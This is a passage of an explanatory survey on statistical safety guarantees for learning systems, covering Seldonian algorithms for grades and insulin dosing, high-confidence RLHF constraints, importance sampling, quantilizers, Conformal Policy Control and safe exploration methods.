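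A test on real data used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average grades over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.27 between the average errors. Three quasi-Seldonian variants, with a limit of 0.05, had gaps of 0.03 or less and slightly larger errors overall. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04.

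In this experiment, the researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithms always returned a solution. But these training sets are nearly identical, so the result is weak evidence of how often the algorithms would fail on fresh data.

A second experiment is more informative about failures. The researchers drew 250 random training sets at each of several sizes and had the algorithms predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the user's limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often broke it when the training sets were small, even for definitions they were built to enforce. The Seldonian algorithms' reliability came with lower accuracy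 in some cases and with frequent answers of No Solution Found when data was scarce.

### Insulin doses

Predicting a grade doesn't change the grade, so old records can test any new prediction rule. But an insulin calculator affects the blood sugar levels it is judged on, and the available histories were recorded under the old settings. Thomas and colleagues therefore had their algorithm use importance sampling, which reweights the old histories to estimate what new settings would have done.

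Their simulated patient has type 1 diabetes and eats three meals a day, at random times and of random sizes. Before each meal, the calculator recommends

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are two settings that suit different people differently. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, eaten when blood sugar is on target, a CR of 10 gives 6 units of insulin and a CR of 8.5 gives about 7.1. For this patient, a CR near 10 works well and one near 8.5 often causes dangerously low blood sugar. An imaginary physician, who doesn't know this, proposes a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. Each day, the calculator uses a random pair of settings from these ranges.

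The algorithm can replace the physician's ranges with any of 27 narrower ones. The objective penalises any departure from the target, with twice the weight for low blood sugar. The constraint is that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, must not become more common than under the physician's ranges, again with a δ of 5%. Because there are only 27 candidates, the algorithm tests them all on the same data instead of splitting it. To avoid lucky passes, it divides the 5% by 28 (27 candidates plus the physician's ranges), which makes each test much stricter, and then picks the best candidate that passed. It uses t-tests, so it is quasi-Seldonian.

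In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement with as little as one month of data, and always did with about five months. It never made low blood sugar more common. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often did when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. After about 75 days of data, this ordinary algorithm was also safe at least 95% of the time, which is roughly when the quasi-Seldonian one began to return new settings frequently. For this patient, then, the safety test caused little delay. Without the test, the user would have needed to know that 75 days of data was enough, and an ordinary user would not have known this.

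The researchers repeated the experiment with ten simulated adults and four definitions of bad behaviour, running 32 trials for each combination, and the error rate stayed below 5% throughout. The choice of definition affected how much data the algorithm needed. When the user counted only the time spent below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the algorithm took longer to find a solution, probably because most days then contained little or no information about the risk. In the first experiment, the original patient's high blood sugar had increased. When the user added the constraint that it must not increase, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial, because none of the 27 options could meet that constraint and also improve on the physician's ranges.

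Thomas and colleagues argue that the physician's preset ranges, which the algorithm could not go outside, were not enough to ensure safety. The ranges included dangerous settings, and the ordinary algorithm, confined to the same ranges, still often made low blood sugar more common. This argument holds for the comparison between the algorithms, but the physician's choice still matters because it sets the standard that the new settings have to meet. A guarantee of no more low blood sugar than before is weak if the original ranges were bad. The guarantee also doesn't cover the months of data collection, when the calculator used settings from the whole range, including the dangerous part.

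The algorithm also used a rough model, a second simulated patient who responded similarly to the first. The model was too inaccurate to choose doses, and the settings that worked best in it would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the first patient. The algorithm used it only to make the estimates less noisy. Without the model, the error rate was higher but still well under 5%.

### The same test for language models

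*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to chatbots. It starts from Safe RLHF, which trains a chatbot to keep its average score from a learned cost model below a limit but doesn't check that the average will stay below the limit on new prompts. The high-confidence version sets aside some prompts before training. After training, the chatbot answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test with a δ of 10% gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns No Solution Found, and the developer can go back to the original model.

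During training, the chatbot has to meet a stricter limit than the real one, so that it will probably pass the test. The extra margin grows with the spread of the cost scores, and the researchers set its size by experiment.

The experiment measured the failure rate by training a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts. Every model passed its safety test and met the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Thirty successes are barely enough to support the 10% claim. If the failure rate were 10%, there would be a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent trials, and these trials were not fully independent because the training sets overlapped. Since the test never rejected a model, the experiment also can't show what the test adds to the stricter training.

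In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used the larger LLaMA3.2-3B and tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12, running each setting only once. The high-confidence method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

With 4,000 held-out prompts, as in that experiment, the statistical margin is only about a fiftieth of the standard deviation of the scores. Sampling error therefore matters much less than what the cost model measures. The guarantee limits the average score, so harmless answers can offset very harmful ones. If 1% of answers score 50 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.5 and the chatbot passes.

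It is also doubtful that a score of zero marks the line between harmful and harmless. The cost model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the more harmful one, and its training depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score would fit the human judgements equally well, but could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so nothing in their training ties zero to that line.

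The researchers also had a version of GPT-4, which doesn't rely on the cost model, judge the answers. On 100 new prompts, it rated the high-confidence LLaMA model more harmless than the Safe RLHF one in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, and more helpful in 55 and less helpful in 30. The high-confidence model also did better on a separate set of prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, and the results for another model, Qwen2.5-3B, were similar. The lead in harmlessness is encouraging, but for either model alone it is small enough to be chance.

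### Related guarantees since 2025

Other researchers have extended the approach to new kinds of problems, sometimes requiring more information from the user. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) covers agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Its algorithm tests a given list of candidate policies and returns the best one that passes, or no solution if none passes. But the user must also supply a set of policies that the partners might be following, which requires knowledge of part of the environment.

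*SMC-ES* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for control policies, though it does not use the Seldonian name. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the policy will break a safety constraint or earn less than a stated minimum reward in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. As in the tumour example, ε limits bad runs and δ limits errors by the algorithm. The scenarios come from a specified distribution of starting states and other uncertain conditions, so somebody has to describe the environment well enough to generate them.

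### What the user still has to supply

The user of a Seldonian algorithm needs to know much less than the user of an ordinary one. The safety test depends only on results, so the user does not need to understand how the candidate policy works, how the algorithm found it, or which policies the algorithm passed over. The user also does not need to know the transition probabilities, because the held-out data reflect them.

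The algorithm's safety bounds are reliable only if the data represent the conditions in which the agent will be used. A thousand runs of the can robot in one office may be poor evidence of its safety in another. The bounds also assume that the data points are independent. If the runs come from ten weeks, and violations cluster in weeks when the battery was faulty, the data are worth closer to ten independent observations than to a thousand. The algorithm cannot detect either problem from the formula for the bound, so someone who knows how the data were collected has to judge whether the assumptions hold.

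The user also needs a *g* that they can measure. A day of blood sugar readings is easy to score, but scoring a robot against Asimov's first law would require a record of whether it had harmed anyone, including harm that appeared later or went unreported. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not deal with unwanted behaviour the user never considered. If the measure is itself a learned model, as with the chatbots, the guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

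Finally, the user needs an acceptable fallback for when the algorithm returns No Solution Found. A patient can keep the physician's settings, and a hospital without a tumour classifier can rely on its doctors. But Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework may not be viable for systems that have to act and have no earlier policy to return to.

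## Can a trusted older policy stand in for knowledge of the environment?

Many users who want a new policy already have an old one whose behaviour they accept, such as a physician's insulin settings or the software that ran a robot last year. They can use this reference policy as a fallback, and they can also use its logs, which record how the real environment responded to its actions. By reweighting the logs, a user can estimate how a different policy would have done, even without knowing any transition probabilities.

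### Reweighting old logs

Suppose that when the can robot's battery is low, its old policy recharges 70% of the time, waits 25% and searches 5%. A new policy, meant to collect more cans, would recharge 10% of the time, wait 20% and search 70%. The user has logs of 1,000 low-battery periods under the old policy. The robot searched in 50 of them, and five of those searches drained the battery completely.

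The new policy searches 14 times as often as the old one, so the user counts each flat battery in the logs 14 times. This gives an estimate of 70 flat batteries per 1,000 periods, or 7%. The estimate is correct, because the new policy searches 70% of the time and one search in ten runs the battery flat, but the user didn't need the one-in-ten figure to calculate it.

This is importance sampling, the technique behind the insulin experiment. Let *p(x)* be how often situation *x* comes up, old(*a*|*x*) and new(*a*|*x*) the probabilities that the two policies choose action *a* in it, and *ℓ(x, a)* the average harm that follows. The new policy's average harm, summed over all situations and actions, is

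Σ *p(x)* · new(*a*|*x*) · *ℓ(x, a)* = Σ *p(x)* · old(*a*|*x*) · [new(*a*|*x*) / old(*a*|*x*)] · *ℓ(x, a)*

Multiplying and dividing by old(*a*|*x*) makes the right-hand side an average over what the old policy does, so the user can estimate it from the logs. The environment enters only through *p* and *ℓ*, which are the same for both policies.

The same trick works for whole histories. The probability of a history is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. In the ratio of a history's probabilities under the two policies, the transition probabilities cancel, leaving the product of the action ratios at each step.

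### Missing actions and long histories

Dividing by old(*a*|*x*) fails if it is zero. If the old policy never searched on a low battery, the logs contain no flat batteries and the estimate for the new policy is zero, however dangerous searching is. The estimate is almost as unreliable when the old policy rarely took an action. If it searched once in 1,000 periods, the ratio would be 700, and the estimate would be 0% or 70% depending on how that one search turned out. The insulin experiment avoided this problem because the logs covered every setting the algorithm could choose.

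Long histories make the estimate less reliable because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 50-step history, the ratio for that history is about 117. A few such histories can then dominate the estimate.

How much this matters depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of histories by dividing the actual number by the average squared ratio. If the new policy chooses the two actions with probabilities of 55% and 45%, 1,000 histories are still worth about 600. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the average squared ratio is nearly five million, and the 1,000 histories are worthless. The insulin algorithm also avoided this problem, because each day was a separate history with one choice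 of settings.

### Capping the ratio

A user can also turn the ratio into a safety limit. Suppose the new policy never takes any action more than β (beta) times as often as the old policy would in the same situation. Every term in the sum for the new policy's harm is then at most β times the matching term for the old policy, so

average harm under the new policy ≤ β × average harm under the old policy

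If the reference policy causes harm in 0.1% of cases and β is 20, the new policy causes it in at most 2%. The argument holds for any kind of harm, so the limit also applies to harms that the user never thought of, which a Seldonian safety test cannot cover.

The limit depends on how well the old policy's harm rate is known, though. If a thousand logged cases contain no harm, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, and a β of 20 raises that bound to about 6%. In a task with many steps, the cap must apply to the whole history, so a total ratio of 20 spread evenly over 50 steps allows only about 1.06 per step.

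The best policy under such a cap takes the highest-scoring action β times as often as the old policy did, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%. The actions it uses made up 1/β of the old policy's behaviour, so with a β of 20, the agent picks at random from the top 5% of what the old policy might have done.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this kind of agent, which she called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A *q*-quantilizer picks from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions, so its expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the distribution itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor was concerned about objectives that leave something out, such as an instruction to make money on the stock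 market that doesn't say to avoid crashing it. If human traders very rarely do things that crash the market, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so either.

Penalising unusual actions does not give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximising reward minus such a penalty tends to settle on one action, and there is no limit on how harmful that action could be in ways the reward misses. The essay also shows that the quantilizer's own guarantee covers only harms, not harms minus benefits. If an old policy does great unnoticed harm in 1% of cases and equally great unnoticed good in another 1%, its average effect is zero, but a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones.

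*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a more practical objection, that it is unclear where the trusted distribution comes from or how to choose *q*. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Repeated decisions are also a problem, because an agent that picks from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

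### Improving on an old policy with confidence

Reinforcement learning researchers also studied how to replace an old policy without ending up with a worse one. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses logs from other policies to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected reward. In the follow-up, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ, and none of its settings need expert tuning.

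A user can run the algorithm again as more data come in, but each run adds to the risk of accepting a bad policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) put the chance of accepting one over *k* rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to *k*δ in the paper's errata. With a δ of 5%, the limit after ten rounds is 50% rather than 10%. The later Seldonian work treats these methods as a special case in which lower reward is the only bad behaviour the user can specify.

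*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids importance sampling, partly because the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in the logs for each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It puts the remaining probability on whichever other action looks best in a model estimated from the logs. The can robot's logs contain only 50 searches on a low battery, so with a threshold of 100 it would still search 5% of the time in that state and put the other 95% on either waiting or recharging.

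Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. Their formula gives a very conservative threshold for how much data makes unrestricted optimisation safe. For a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95, a δ of 5% and an acceptable loss of a tenth of the maximum return, the threshold is about 8.2 million examples of every move in every square. In practice, somebody chooses the threshold. With thresholds that Laroche and colleagues found by experiment, the method did better than its rivals across 100,000 simulated data sets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

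Copying the old policy requires its action probabilities, which may not have been recorded if the old policy was a group of doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated the probabilities from the logs, proved that a safety guarantee still holds, and found little loss of performance. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024), however, reports that performance drops significantly when the algorithm has to estimate the old policy. Its method changes the old policy only at the few points where the data strongly support a change. A doctor can then review each change, which helps a user who understands the patient better than the algorithm does.

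### How Conformal Policy Control sets the cap

A user still needs a way to choose β. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented in 2026, calculates it from a risk tolerance α (alpha), such as "at most 3% flat batteries". Conformal methods are statistical methods that use held-out data to set a threshold, so that the probability of an error on the next case stays below a chosen level.

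The method starts from a safe old policy and a new policy that someone has optimised in any way they like. It cuts each of the new policy's probabilities down to at most β times the old one, then rescales them to add up to 100%. For the can robot on a low battery, with β at 2:

| Policy | Recharge | Wait | Search | Battery runs flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| New | 10% | 20% | 70% | 7% |
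| New, after the cut | 10% | 20% | 10% | |
| New, after rescaling | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |

A very small β gives back the old policy and a very large one gives the new policy. Because of the rescaling, the limit on harm is the old level multiplied by β divided by the total left after the cut, rather than by β alone. Here that multiplier is 2 / 0.4 = 5. The robot now searches five times as often as before, so the harm from any cause could be up to five times the old level.

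To choose β, the algorithm uses logs of the old policy that were not used to train the new one. It starts with the smallest value of β and works upwards. At each value it reweights the logs to estimate the harm, adding one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome and the largest weight. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and keeps the last value that passed. Searching upwards matters because the estimated harm can fall again at a higher β, and accepting any value with a low enough estimate would favour those that passed by chance.

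With the 1,000 logged periods and a β of 2, each flat battery gets a weight of 5. The five real flat batteries and the imaginary one have a combined weight of 30 out of a total of 1,005, or just under 3%. A user with a 3% tolerance therefore gets a β of about 2. Someone who knew the environment could have used a β of up to about 2.6, so the lack of knowledge makes the policy somewhat more cautious.

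The robot can follow the resulting policy by rejection sampling. The new policy proposes an action, and the software accepts it with probability

min(1, β × old probability / new probability)

or else asks for another proposal. Here it accepts every proposal to recharge or wait but only one search in seven, so it needs 2.5 proposals per action on average. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw proposals from the old policy. Neither version requires retraining, and the user can change α later and reuse the same two policies.

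Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε

where *B* is the largest possible loss. ε measures how much β would change, as a fraction, if one of the logged cases had been different. In the robot's logs, one more flat battery among the 50 searches would lower β from about 2.0 to 1.6. If *B* is 1 and ε averages 0.01, a tolerance of 3% becomes a guarantee of about 4%. A tolerance of 0.1% becomes about 1.1%, so for rare harms the extra term can be much larger than the limit the user asked for.

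The proof also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, computing them would require summing over every order in which the data could have arrived. The algorithm instead treats all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample. The experiments are therefore important evidence that the method works as implemented.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the statistical core of the method without changing any policy. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand medical questions, which another model had split into separate claims. They removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share doesn't always fall as the filter gets stricter. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from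 25% to 33%. Earlier conformal methods could not directly handle a loss that behaves this way.

Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method met all 20 targets, from 0.5% to 10%, and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the limit applies to errors the model could detect.

In the second experiment, an agent chose which records to label to train a prediction model. The three data sets covered a robot arm, aircraft wings and medical spending, with between 1,503 and 33,005 records each. The researchers marked unusual records, which an agent looking for informative examples prefers, as likely to be infeasible. The agent started with 48 records and chose ten more. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while the model's error fell, and on some data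 sets the error fell further than without the constraint.

The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and the researchers retrained it on its results over 20 rounds. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. With it, the share of invalid proposals followed the tolerance the user set. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

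A 60% failure rate is too high for insulin doses, though reasonable for laboratory proposals. Another test in the appendix used a tolerance of 40%. Every experiment that controlled a policy allowed failures in at least one case in five, and none shows how well the method works when the harm to be avoided is rare and serious.

Limiting harm to a very low rate also requires much more data. With *n* logged cases, the imaginary bad case alone adds 1/(*n* + 1) to the estimate, even for the old policy. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 logged cases, none of them harmful. A new policy that takes some action five times as often as the old one requires about 5,000.

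### What the user still has to know

Prinster and colleagues say that the user doesn't need access to the new policy's training, the right type of model, or any tuned settings. This greatly reduces what an ordinary user must know. The new policy can be another company's network, one that nobody understands, because the method uses only the probabilities of the policy's actions.

The user must have an old policy whose true risk is at most α. The researchers consider this a mild requirement because any policy with an acceptable risk will do, and a user who knows little can set α loosely. Someone still has to establish the old policy's risk. If the calibration fails, the algorithm returns the old policy, which offers no protection if that policy is unsafe.

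The software must also be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. This is easy for the owner of a language model, who can read the probability of every word, but a company that sells access to a model may not reveal those probabilities. The ratio of the two probabilities can be estimated instead, though the researchers acknowledge that estimation error voids the guarantee. If the old policy always takes the same action in a given situation, it gives every other action zero probability, so capping the ratio forces the new policy to take that same action.

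Finally, the environment must stay the same, and the situations the agent meets must not depend on which policy it follows. These conditions suit a chatbot answering separate questions. But a robot's actions affect where it ends up next, so its user would have to treat a whole run as one action, and the ratios would multiply again.

### Averages and Seldonian guarantees

Conformal Policy Control limits the average harm over all the data sets that might have been collected. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use their own data, as in the tumour example, with a limit of 1%. Ignoring the extra term with ε, Conformal Policy Control would allow 200 hospitals to have a harm rate of 5% if the other 800 had none, because the average would still be 1%. A Seldonian algorithm with a δ of 5% would let only about 50 hospitals exceed 1%, but it wouldn't limit how far they exceeded it.

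A user can convert one guarantee into the other by setting a stricter limit. Conformal Policy Control would need an average limit of 0.25% to ensure that at most 5% of hospitals exceed a harm rate of 5%. A Seldonian user could keep the average harm rate below 1% by setting both the limit and δ to 0.5%.

Prinster and colleagues see the main difference as that a Seldonian safety test can only accept or reject a policy, whereas their method can restrain an unsafe policy until it meets the tolerance. But a Seldonian algorithm could also use a restrained policy, because its guarantee holds however it chooses its candidate. A designer could use some of the data to choose β, treat the restrained policy as the candidate, and run the safety test on the remaining data.

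## Can an agent learn safely if nothing is known about its environment?

Seldonian algorithms and capped policies learn from records of what an earlier policy did. An agent with no such records has to try actions to learn what they do, and some mistakes can't be undone.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers. In one environment the left lever is fatal and the right one is harmless, and in another the reverse is true. The agent observes the same things in both until it pulls a lever, so it has the same probability *p* of pulling the left lever in each. Its chance of disaster is therefore *p* in the first environment and 1 − *p* in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

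More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no information about which lever is fatal. If it faces ten such choices in a row, each with a new pair of levers, its chance of surviving is at most 1 in 1,024 for at least one arrangement of the fatal levers.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with rewards. One action earns a point each time, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. There are two possible environments, which differ in which action leads to the trap. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, every algorithm has high regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can't ignore an untried action, because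 it might lead to high rewards forever, but it can't risk trying it either, because it might lead to the trap.

The argument proves that no algorithm is safe in both environments, but a particular agent may still avoid harm in the environment it is actually in. The argument also assumes that the mistake is permanent. If somebody can reset the agent, it can pull each lever once to learn which is which. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes resets or an environment without traps, and Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, which can be reset, but not in surgery, where the harm can be permanent.

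### A known harmless action

Now suppose the agent can also wait, and the user knows that waiting is harmless. An agent that always waits is safe in both environments, but it never finds out which lever is good. An agent that pulls a lever with total probability *q* has at least a *q*/2 chance of disaster in one of the environments. A user who accepts a 1% risk can therefore let the agent pull a lever in at most 2% of runs.

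An agent can stay safe by taking a harmless action, but having such an action isn't enough for it to learn safely. Returning "No Solution Found", as a Seldonian algorithm can, is a harmless action, but one isn't always available. A surgical robot, for example, can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

To do better than waiting, the agent needs some information about the levers before it pulls one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, since nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. Kosoy is more optimistic, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do. Getting that knowledge into the algorithm is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Researchers have mainly relied on a safe starting policy, limits on how abruptly the environment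 can change, damage that the agent can survive, and a mentor.

### Starting from a safe policy

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, consider a rover on Mars that can predict where its movements will take it, but not which ground is hazardous. The user supplies the transition probabilities and a baseline policy that already meets a limit on average cost. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, starts each episode by following the baseline for a fixed number of steps. It then estimates the cost of each action in each state and adds a margin for error. It looks for policies that would meet the limit even if every cost were as high as this margin allows, and follows the one with the highest plausible reward for the rest of the episode. Because the episodes get longer, the agent spends a shrinking share of its time on the baseline.

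An untried action counts as having the highest possible cost, 1. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can therefore plan to take untried actions in at most one step in ten. The margins shrink slowly. In a problem with two states, three actions and one limit, with δ at 5%, an action tried 1,000 times in 10,000 steps still has a margin of 0.13.

Zheng and Ratliff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent follows while learning meets the limit. Over *T* steps, its regret grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the average loss per step falls towards zero. However, they assume rather than prove that some policy passes the pessimistic test in the first episode. In practice, they run the baseline until one does. They also assume that the baseline can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. C-UCRL therefore solves an easier problem than the two levers, one in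 which the agent doesn't know how much each action counts towards the limit but can always recover.

### Smooth environments

Many users don't know the transition probabilities but do know that small changes in an action have small effects. Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second scores 0.2 on some measure of danger, the limit is 0.5, and the score rises by at most 0.5 for each extra metre per second. Any speed up to 1.6 metres per second is then safe, even if nobody has tried it. The agent can try 1.6 metres per second and use the result to extend the safe range. But if the score can rise twice as fast as the user thinks, it could be 0.8 at that speed, so the user's figure has to be right.

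*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines a smoothness assumption with a safe starting policy. The user supplies a policy that meets the cost limit under every model of the environment consistent with what they know, which might be a simulator and a bound on its error. The user must also know how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and how complicated the dynamics can be. The theory assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution.

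Before each action, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the starting policy, and checks the total against the budget. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 10, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 12, but if the estimate is 16, the starting policy takes over. Between episodes, the agent practises in its learned model of the environment. A practice run ends when the starting policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid a takeover where it can do better itself.

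Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average regret per episode goes to zero.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* needs similar prior knowledge, including enough to identify a policy that is safe by some margin. It draws many possible models of the environment, instead of using one pessimistic estimate, and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real environment. The policies are then safe in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and after a finite number of episodes the agent finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through gradual changes that are safe all the way. The agent may never find a better policy if reaching it would require passing through unsafe ones.

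The proof requires at least 18 billion models for a state with 45 measurements, an error bound of 1 and a δ of 5%. The researchers acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

Both methods drove a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. Wendl and colleagues started from a policy trained in a simulator. Averaged over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the starting policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* started from recordings of real drives and reports higher rewards and no breach of the limit, averaged over three runs. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction had higher costs.

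These results on difficult hardware are encouraging, but they don't test the theorems directly. In both cases, a group of neural networks estimated the uncertainty, and nobody has proved that such estimates meet the theorems' conditions. Both methods also rely on resets between episodes, and a car that hits a tyre can usually start again.

### Learning from damage

An agent that can survive some damage can learn which actions are unsafe by trying them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that receives a signal of 1 after an action that causes damage and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, the agent chooses among slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage, and stops using a machine once it causes damage. This rule eventually removes every unsafe machine and never removes a safe one.

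Suppose three of ten machines are unsafe, and each causes damage on one pull in ten. An unsafe machine lasts ten pulls on average, so the agent pulls unsafe machines about 30 times. If it chooses at random among the remaining machines, the expected time to remove all three is at most about 127 pulls. If they caused damage on one pull in a million, that bound would be 12.7 million pulls. A user therefore can't tell when the agent has removed every unsafe machine without knowing how rare the damage can be.

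Each unsafe machine causes damage exactly once before the agent drops it. An agent that can withstand three units of damage is therefore certain to survive, while one that can withstand only two will eventually be destroyed. If the first damage is fatal, as with the levers, the rule does not protect the agent.

A user may also accept machines that cause damage up to 10% of the time. A single incident is then weak evidence that a machine is unsafe, so the agent needs a statistical test. If the test may wrongly reject at most 5% of the machines that cause damage 5% of the time or less, the agent may need about 146 pulls on average to identify each machine that exceeds the 10% limit.

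Damage can also come some time after the action that made it possible, for example when a robot drives towards a wall too fast to stop. For problems with *S* states and *A* actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe action in every state is at most

(*L* + 1) × (*SA* / ρ) × ln(*SA* + 1)

*L* is the longest delay before the damage can show, and ρ (rho) is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. With two states, three actions, ρ = 0.1 and *L* = 4, the limit is 584 trials. The theorem assumes that the agent can try any action in any state at will, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

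In the researchers' simulation, a robot learned over two million episodes which actions were unsafe in a room with an obstacle. Each episode ended after 100 steps or a collision. A second agent used this knowledge to learn a route to a goal, and reached it in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. An ordinary agent reached the goal in 49 of 100 test runs after 50,000 episodes. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes used to learn what was unsafe.

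A companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), gives the agent a damage budget, which shows how close it is to the limit. Suppose a drone can survive two knocks, and flying through a narrow gap may knock it once but always leaves it able to land safely. The flight needs a budget of one, so the drone may attempt it after one knock but not after two. In general, the budget an action needs is the immediate damage it could do plus the smallest budget that would be enough afterwards, in the worst case. A policy is certain to stay within the total if it never takes an action that needs more than the remaining budget. To calculate these budgets, somebody has to know which outcomes are possible, though not how likely they are.

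An agent can learn from a bad experience to avoid a worse one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. Their theory doesn't cover this kind of learning, and they suggest it for future work.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows which lever is safe can show the agent. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Once the advisor has pulled the left lever, the agent knows that lever is safe.

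The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which must be true. It picks a hypothesis at random, giving more weight to likelier ones, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If at least one hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take the action the agent intends, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor. The agent removes hypotheses that become too unlikely.

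For an agent that plans about *H* steps ahead, the bound on total regret grows as *H*^(3/4) and the number of delegations as *H*^(1/4). Planning sixteen times further ahead therefore makes the regret bound eight times larger but only doubles the number of delegations. The agent can also outperform its advisor, who needs to act optimally only occasionally. But the regret bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves a constant in it unspecified. If that constant is 1, the bound is uninformative for ten hypotheses unless *H* is above a million, and for a thousand hypotheses unless *H* is above 10^18.

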